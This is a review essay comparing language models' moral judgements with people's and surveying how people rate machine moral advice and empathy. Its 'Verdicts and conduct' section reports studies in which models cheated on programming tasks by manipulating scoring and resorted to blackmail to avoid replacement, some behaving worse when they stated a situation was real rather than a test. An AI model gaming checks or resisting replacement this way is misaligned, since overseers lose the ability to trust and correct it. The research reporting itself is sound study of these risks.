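Researchers can compare a language model's answers to moral questions with people's answers without knowing how the model works. Close agreement would be evidence that a machine can match human verdicts, but weaker evidence of how the machine reaches them.

### Learning verdicts from examples

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a language model everyday morality. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a model that already answered common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements collected from crowdworkers. Delphi's answers were short and often sensible. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classified throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

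Delphi gave the same answer as the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the situations held back from its training. GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, did so on 60.2%. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), GPT-3 scored 82.8% when its prompt included some worked examples, so its lower score was probably due partly to a prompt that didn't make clear what kind of answer was wanted. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These figures are weak evidence about the much stronger models that developers have released since.

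Delphi reached 86.9% after training on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the full set. Everyday moral verdicts must therefore have enough pattern that a learner doesn't need to see nearly every kind of case. But the underlying model had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and the test situations came from the same collections as the training examples.

Members of the public soon tested Delphi on other kinds of situation. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it considered spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. They also found it easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocide statements from it. The website carried a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures. The people who supplied its judgements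 were mostly educated, white Americans.

"Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment" describes Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's moral judgements, as half of a method proposed by John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls suggested collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them. He later added that principles of justice should also correct the judgements, with a person adjusting each until they fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Delphi does only the first half, because it predicts what people would say about a case but does not check that answer against its other answers or revise any of them. It therefore gives moral verdicts without doing much moral reasoning.

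### How close the match is

In 2023 Danica Dillion and co-authors compared people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of GPT-3.5, a model not trained specifically on moral judgements. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. However, a correlation shows only whether the ratings rise and fall together. If people rated three acts –4, 0 and 4, and a model rated them –1, 0 and 1, the correlation would be perfect even though the model rated the worst act as only slightly wrong. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) describe a similar result from a study by Grizzard and co-authors. The model's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's but differed from the human average on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

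A second worry is that Dillion's scenarios came from published psychology studies, so similar text may well have been in the model's training data. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from –4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). These are four of the average ratings, with the original version first:

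| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | –2.94 / 0.48 | –3.90 / –3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / –1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | –2.78 / 1.24 | –3.96 / –1.59 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | –2.36 / 1.22 | –3.47 / –3.28 |

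On the original scenarios, the ratings of all four models in the study correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings changed by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25, so the extra training made hardly any difference.

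GPT-4o-mini agreed with people less closely on the reworded scenarios than on the originals, much as Wittgenstein's pupil continued a number series as the teacher expected up to 1,000 and then differently. The model might have treated the strange wording as a typing error, but its instructions said that surprising words were not errors. People also disagreed with one another more about the reworded scenarios, so there was a less definite human verdict to match. That might explain some of the drop in correlation, but not why the model still strongly condemned someone who shut out a mosquito.

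Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that language models generalise by similarity of wording and not of meaning is too sweeping. The two Llama models' judgements shifted more than half as far as people's did, and the older Delphi distinguished killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child. All four models are out of date, and a current one may well take account of the mosquito. The experiment is still worth repeating, since it can distinguish a model that has learned what makes an act wrong from one that has learned which sentences people condemn.

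They also cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and co-authors that no practical method could use observations of human behaviour alone to produce a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If so, any model produced this way must differ from us on some moral questions. Like other intractability results, the proof does not identify these questions or show whether anyone is likely to ask them.

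Models have also changed their verdicts when a question was reworded but its meaning stayed the same. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that ChatGPT, asked in different wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a more regular pattern in 2025. The models they tested preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, and most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Such a model might answer "no" both when the carer asks whether to tell the patient tonight and when he asks whether to wait until morning. Cheung and her co-authors traced these biases to the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so learning from human text may not inevitably produce them.

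### Agreement for different reasons

Models' moral judgements could consistently match people's even if the models interpreted a case differently. Wu and Dreher used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher collected ratings on the same scales from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

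Most of the models broadly matched people on character, rating a doctor who reported the fraud higher than one who kept quiet. But the models' ratings of motive differed from people's. The smaller human group thought a doctor who reported the fraud acted more from duty than one who kept quiet, but no more from a wish to help others. All five models rated the wish to help higher for the doctor who reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated the whistleblower 0.66 points higher for hostility towards colleagues, whereas the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

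In Wu and Dreher's study, people who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate his character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. The models might therefore rate the character of a doctor who reports a real fraud mainly to ruin a rival higher than people would. Wu and Dreher point out that each respondent rated motive and character together, so the results cannot show that either people or models first inferred a motive and then used it to judge him. The study also used only one story, and newer models now exist.

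Models match human verdicts less closely when people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they compared how often commenters and a model judged the behaviour acceptable, asking the model once for each human judgement. They tested ten models, most of them since superseded, from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families.

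When nearly all the commenters agreed about an act, the models found it acceptable about as often as the commenters did. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share was off by about 34 percentage points. For example, if half the commenters found an act acceptable, a model might find it acceptable 84% of the time. In such cases, even the best models often gave one dominant answer, usually "acceptable".

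The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's comments. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The commenters read the original posts, but the models read shortened retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which were meant to stop them from recognising the forum. The retellings may have left out details that mattered to people. The study also compares one model with many people. A carer asked about the same dilemma thirty times would probably give the same verdict and mention the same few values each time. The results suggest that one model is a poor substitute for a population, but they do not show that its reasoning is narrower than one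 person's. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with sets of values drawn from people's comments, the fit improved by 64.3%, so the models could use a wider range of values than they did by default.

In 2026 Julia Haas and co-authors proposed testing whether models give appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, which they call moral competence, and not only whether the answers look right. Changing one relevant detail at a time, as Schröder and colleagues did, tests this better than asking a model to explain itself, because the answer should change with the detail.

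### Emotion in the story

Emotion is one detail researchers have varied. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), Saim and Jiang took 4,678 everyday situations whose morality people dispute, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 then wrote two more versions of each, one in which the narrator felt a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy...") and one in which the narrator felt a negative emotion, such as remorse. Seven models rated the acceptability of each version on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much the added emotion changed the average rating. The last row comes from four people who rated 100 of the situations.

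| Judge | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | –1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | –0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | –0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | –0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | –0.12 | –0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang report that positive emotions raised acceptability and negative emotions lowered it, but both effects appeared in only four of the seven models. This is in large part because remorse, a negative emotion, tended to make an act more acceptable. Relief, a positive one, often made it less acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator had expected to be caught. Without those two emotions, all seven models' averages move in the predicted directions, though two do so by only a few hundredths of a point. The stronger models' ratings moved much less than those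 of the small models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were recent when tested, but their developers have since released newer models.

They also tested the models on claims about what a person deserves. It is reasonable, for example, to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Each set contained two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. Adding a negative emotion reversed the average ratings, putting the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones, in 20% of the sets for Llama 3.1 8B and 3% for GPT-5.1.

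The emotion in these experiments is the narrator's, not the judge's. Saim and Jiang compare their results to a theory about people who use their own feelings to guide their judgements, but for a model, the phrase "feeling joy" is only information about somebody else. In the induced-disgust experiments, by contrast, the participants drank the bitter drink themselves.

A narrator's emotion can also be a good reason to change a verdict. Some of the rewritten versions began "Out of compassion" or "Out of anger", which states the person's motive. Most people would judge a mother who cut off her daughter's internet access out of compassion differently from one who did it out of disgust. Remorse suggests that the person knows they did something wrong, and it raised all four human judges' ratings too. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change in the models' judgements was a mistake. The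 reversals are better evidence of a mistake, because being angry doesn't make it reasonable to expect a treat for cheating.

The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. The prompt included all three versions together and instructed the model to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability, which encouraged it to find a change.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same systematic shifts. Four people are too few to establish this, particularly because they differed so much. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. The average human shifts were about as large as those of GPT-5.1, so the stronger models were close to these four people in the size of their shifts, though not always in the direction.

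Saim and Jiang cite a study that seems to point the opposite way. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen (2025) used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and found that models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. Both findings could be right, because Saim and Jiang's method names the emotion next to the act, whereas people who write about their own lives often leave their feelings to be inferred. A model might give too much weight to the words "feeling fear" and still miss the fear of a patient who has asked three times when the doctor will arrive.

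### Emotion reported by the judge

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the judge's own emotion. It used a game in which two players earn 30 points together and one of them decides how to split the points. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or punish the player who made it. Punishing takes between 0 and 9 of the observer's points and reduces that player's earnings to zero. The other player gets no compensation, so the observer gains nothing except perhaps the satisfaction of seeing unfairness punished.

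In the main experiment, 1,017 adults played the observer for 60 rounds, which covered splits from 15:15 to 20:10 at every level of cost. After seeing each split, and again after deciding, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a scale from –100 to 100, and how intense the feeling was. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time telling it to play a person with one participant's age, gender and personality scores. The study's 4,068 "agents" are therefore four models given different profiles. Another 142 adults took part in follow-up experiments, bringing the human total to 1,159.

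People punished more often as the split became more unfair, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more than people overall. They mostly accepted a 15:15 split but punished a 16:14 split almost every time, and their behaviour changed little as the splits got worse. They were also less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 even tended to punish more when punishment cost more.

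When a split was unfair, observers who reported more unpleasant feelings punished more often. The correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was –0.19 for people, –0.10 for GPT-3.5, –0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, –0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and –0.73 for o3-mini. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that feelings were more closely tied to punishment in o3-mini than in people.

There is a simpler explanation. Each point in these correlations is one person, or one role that a model played. The role descriptions included scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. A model told to play somebody who cannot bear unfairness will probably report more outrage and also punish more, even if the reported outrage has no influence on the punishment.

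Liu and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the request to report feelings. They estimated that the request roughly doubled the odds of punishing for both people and o3-mini, and multiplied them more than fivefold for DeepSeek-R1 and about elevenfold for DeepSeek-V3. They regard this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

The experiment shows that asking for the report changes the decision, but this need not be because the model had an emotion. Once a model has written that it feels –80 about a split, a decision to punish is the more natural continuation, as it would be in a story about an angry character. Liu and colleagues also had a separate group of people do sums on the same grid instead of reporting their feelings, and this did not make them punish more. This rules out the explanation that any extra task makes people harsher, but they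 give this result only for people. A useful control for models would be to insert a report that the model had not written, pleasant in some rounds and unpleasant in others, and see whether the decision changed with it.

It is also unclear what cost means for a model. The points are only numbers in its prompt, so a model that gives up 9 of them loses nothing, and its weak response to cost is not surprising. When a model does respond to cost, it may be imitating the way people treat money. The people in the study also had little at stake, but they punished less as the price rose. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost about one US cent.

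The number reported for a feeling might likewise reflect a state inside the model, such as the emotion patterns that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, or only a prediction of what a person would say. Liu and colleagues did not look inside the models. The case for functional emotion would be much stronger if an internal pattern for anger rose at a 16:14 split when nobody had asked for a report, and if weakening that pattern made the models punish less often.

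### Verdicts and conduct

Most of these tests measure how a model judges an act. In the punishment game, the model has to make a choice, but the choice has no real consequences. People's answers to dilemmas did not predict whether they would divert a shock from five mice to one, so there is little reason to assume that a model's answers predict what it will do.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a gap between the reasons models give and the actions they choose. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through keeping to social rules, to following universal principles. Some of the models justified their answers in the language of the highest stages while choosing actions that belonged to a lower one. All the models were also far more consistent across dilemmas than people are. This fits the paper's suggestion that models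 have learned how sophisticated moral reasoning sounds, although the models gave both their reasons and their choices only in words.

Models that can use tools provide a more direct test. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by manipulating how its work was scored. When METR asked it about one such case, o3 repeatedly answered that it had not done what the user intended. It had cheated even though it could recognise the act as wrong, at least in the sense of breaking the terms of the task.

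The same month, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers in situations like the one that led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail. When misconduct was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve the goal they had been given, models from every developer sometimes resorted to it. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the act was unethical before going ahead. Telling the models not to do such things made the misconduct rarer but did not end it. These models are no longer current, and the researchers had deliberately ruled out honest alternatives, so the results do not show how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

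In that study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Its stated belief may not have caused the difference. But questionnaires about moral dilemmas look very much like tests, so a model's answers to them may suggest better behaviour than it would show in a situation it took to be real.

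People with ordinary emotions also act against their own moral standards. Those who gave a more pleasant task to the person they felt empathy for agreed that this was unfair. A model that condemns cheating and also cheats may therefore not be comparable to a psychopath, who on one account knows right from wrong but doesn't care. Its training could easily produce this behaviour. Developers train a model's answers to moral questions partly on people's ratings of them, but they often train it on programming tasks by rewarding it for passing automatic checks.

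This gap matters more for agency than for matching human verdicts. A model's verdict that an act is wrong can be correct even if the model then performs the act. But to act for moral reasons, the model would need its verdict to affect what it does. In people, anticipated guilt seems to help with this, as it did in the trust game. A machine might do it without guilt, perhaps through training that rewards it for acting on its verdicts, but its answers to a questionnaire would not show whether that training had worked.

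## How people rate moral judgements made by machines

Most people tell psychologists that machines should not make moral decisions. But when people read moral advice without knowing who wrote it, they often prefer a machine's answer to a person's. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the experimenters asked.

### Who should decide

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) gave Americans and Canadians short descriptions of decisions on which somebody's life or freedom depended. Some participants read that a person would make the decision, and others that a computer would. They then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents.

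| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operating on Jason, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operating on Jason, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the last three rows, the human and the computer make the same decision with the same result, so participants were not just assuming that the computer would choose worse. A larger version of the drone experiment also varied the result. Half the participants read that the missile missed a terrorist and killed four children, and the other half read that it killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. The better result raised acceptability by 0.71 points on average, but having a colonel decide instead of a computer raised it by 1.63.

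Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they do not believe a machine has a full mind. They asked participants about two capacities that psychologists call agency, the capacity to think and plan (which is much less than moral agency), and experience, the capacity to feel. On a five-point scale, participants rated the parole computer 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. In most of the experiments, both ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability, but when Jason recovered, only the ratings for thinking did.

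That analysis can't establish causation, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it poorly on every measure. Two further experiments varied how capable of thinking and feeling the decision-maker seemed. In one, the decision-maker was always a human colonel, described as having a high or low capacity for feeling and a high or low capacity for thinking. Low feeling reduced his acceptability by 0.48 points and low thinking by 0.56, so people seem to want a decision-maker who can feel, even when all the candidates are human.

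In the other experiment, participants listened to a medical computer that either spoke flatly and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. Participants did not rate the expressive computer as significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a feeling machine may have seemed eerie. But most participants can't have believed it felt much, because its average rating for feeling rose only from 1.14 to 1.95. So the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a machine they were convinced could feel.

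People object to some decisions by machines but accept others. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. They allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. People may also distrust the way they expect machines to reason. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) also reports that people distrust utilitarian advisers.

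A better success rate can overcome people's objection to a computer making the decision, at least when they compare it directly with a human. Bigman and Gray asked participants to choose between a doctor and a computer for Jason's case. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. When separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, the computer's higher success rate made no significant difference.

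### Whose answer is better

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. The moral version uses questions about right and wrong. A machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so the three also suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the person's.

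Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a simplified form of both. For each of ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, they paired two short explanations of why it was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one, and the other was the best of the answers written by 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. For the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent person and meant harm from the start, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

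The 286 American adults in the final sample first compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not as more compassionate. On average, participants chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than the student's, but as the more virtuous in only about one more.

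Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, and 80.1% got more than half right. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Participants may have recognised its answers by their better quality, but 70% mentioned its choice of words and 70% mentioned length. Its answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), also attributes the high ratings to style.

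Students writing a few sentences for a course set a fairly low standard for comparison. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and co-authors compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, which covered an early version, 900 people rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such results with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

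Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested, and gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. In a pilot study, readers who did not know the source rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for the public, 51.3% for business students, and 55.5% for a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Only the public's preference was statistically significant, so the experts showed no clear preference.

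### Empathy and the effect of a label

Researchers have found a similar pattern with compassion. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, wrote ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. The human replies came from the most compassionate of a group of online volunteers in the first two experiments, and from trained volunteers on Toronto crisis lines in the last two. The 556 participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, even when they knew which replies were the machine's. In the last experiment, this was partly because GPT-4's replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care.

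The crisis volunteers usually help people by telephone, where they can hear a caller hesitate and ask what is wrong. In this study, they had to write a single reply to a stranger's paragraph. The raters also had not had the experiences themselves. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes similar weaknesses in a review of 15 studies comparing the empathy of AI and human replies. The pooled results favoured AI, but most of the studies used text, and many relied on stand-ins for the patients.

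The same article summarises nine studies by Rubin and co-authors (2025), with 6,282 participants. The replies compared all came from an AI, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes another experiment with the same result. The more its participants suspected that AI had been used to produce a reply labelled as human, the less empathic they found it.

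Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants received the replies themselves. They felt more heard by the AI's replies overall, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and participants felt about equally heard by people and by the AI.

### What each experiment held fixed

The experiments differ in what participants could see and in what they had to judge:

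| Study | Kept the same | Varied | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray | The decision and its result | Who decides | Is it acceptable for them to decide? |
| Aharoni and colleagues | The act; no labels | The text | Which answer is better? |
| Rubin and co-authors | Replies from an AI | The label | How empathic is the reply? |

Bigman and Gray's participants saw no reasoning from the computer that might have impressed them. Aharoni and colleagues' participants did not know a machine was involved, so they could not object to it, and their choices affected no one. Someone could therefore give both sets of answers consistently if they thought that a machine explains well why robbery is wrong but should not decide whether a child has an operation.

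Many people seem to hold a view like this. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people whether the doctor, the computer, or the doctor after advice from the computer should decide about Jason's operation. Sixty-four chose the doctor with advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only four chose the computer.

The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, helps to separate the effect of knowing the source of advice from the effect of its text. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. A second group read advice from both, accurately labelled, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

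Hiding the labels therefore made a difference of about seven percentage points. The 19-point jump between the first two groups is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, they asked the first group whom they would like advice from and the second which advice was more useful. Those questions can have different answers even after someone has read both replies. In four of the 20 dilemmas, seeing the advice made people less favourable to the AI. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach, and Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

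Some of the conflict remains after allowing for these differences. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding in its title, and that finding covers whom people choose to hear from as well as how they rate the wording. The preference need not be irrational. Like the patient in Stocker's example, who wanted his visitor to care about him, people may want something from the sender that a well-written message cannot supply.

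The comparisons with students, Appiah and the crisis volunteers all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. A newer model might well write better answers, but better answers alone would not remove the objection to letting it decide.

### What a high rating cannot show

A persuasive answer may be wrong. Aharoni and colleagues report that a language model's advice shifted people's judgements about as much when they knew it came from a model as when they thought it came from a human adviser. The model was ChatGPT, and *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes its advice as contradictory, so it cannot have been right every time. A preference for a model's explanations also does not show that its verdicts match people's.

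Most of the acts in the Moral Turing Test were also easy to judge, such as robbing a stranger or punching a boy delivering pizza. The participants were mainly comparing how well each writer explained a verdict, and a writer who has learned what people find convincing can produce good explanations. Aharoni and colleagues compare the model to a psychopath who knows the words but not the music. Appiah's columns are a better test of difficult judgement, but they have no established correct answers, so the raters could rely only on their own opinions.

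Perceived empathy is even weaker evidence of felt empathy. In the label experiments, people found more or less empathy in the same AI reply depending on who they were told had written it. The label was added after the model wrote the reply, so it could not have changed what went on inside the model. The ratings therefore partly measure what readers believe about the author. If a kind message makes the frightened patient on the ward feel less alone, her relief is real and may be a good reason to send such messages, but it doesn't show that the sender felt anything.

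The same caution applies to low ratings. People think a judge should be able to feel, which suggests that many agree with Véliz and the sentimentalists, but their agreement does not make the view true.

### Whether acceptance matters in itself

This reasoning treats a moral judgement like a weather forecast, which is good if it is correct, whoever makes it. Someone might object that morality is partly a practice among people, in which they make demands on each other, give reasons and answer for what they have done. On this view, the prisoner and the victim should be able to recognise that a parole decision comes from somebody entitled to make it. Sparrow's argument about moral authority implies the same for advice. If people cannot accept a machine as a judge, it lacks something a judge needs, even if its verdicts are excellent.

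Disagreement among experts strengthens this view. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that the medical program MedEthEx can only approximate the judgement of whoever trained it, because it cannot learn from ethicists who disagree. If nobody can establish which ethicist is right, a hospital can't justify following the program just by saying it is correct. It also has to explain why the trainer's views should bind everyone else. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* suggests that people's aversion to machines making moral decisions may be a good thing, because ethics requires thinking that we should not hand over.

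People's refusal to accept a judge is not always a reason against the judge. Many people once refused to accept women as judges, and they were wrong. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues similarly that a parent's empathy for a child does not lose its value because the child doubts it is genuine. It also observes that attitudes to AI can change. If acceptance were all that mattered, a machine could become a proper moral judge just because advertising had changed people's attitudes.

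The objection is stronger as a claim about what people have good reason to accept. A prisoner can reasonably refuse a judge who will never have to answer for the decision, however familiar the prisoner is with machines. This objection would not apply in the same way to advice that a human board considers and takes responsibility for, which may be why so many of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the doctor who had a computer's help.

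How people come to accept a machine's advice also matters. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could show people the arguments first and reveal the source later, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying disclosure would let people assess the reasoning without prejudice. But many people care whether a person is speaking to them, and a patient who had confided in the sender of the kind message might reasonably feel deceived to learn in the morning that it was a machine.
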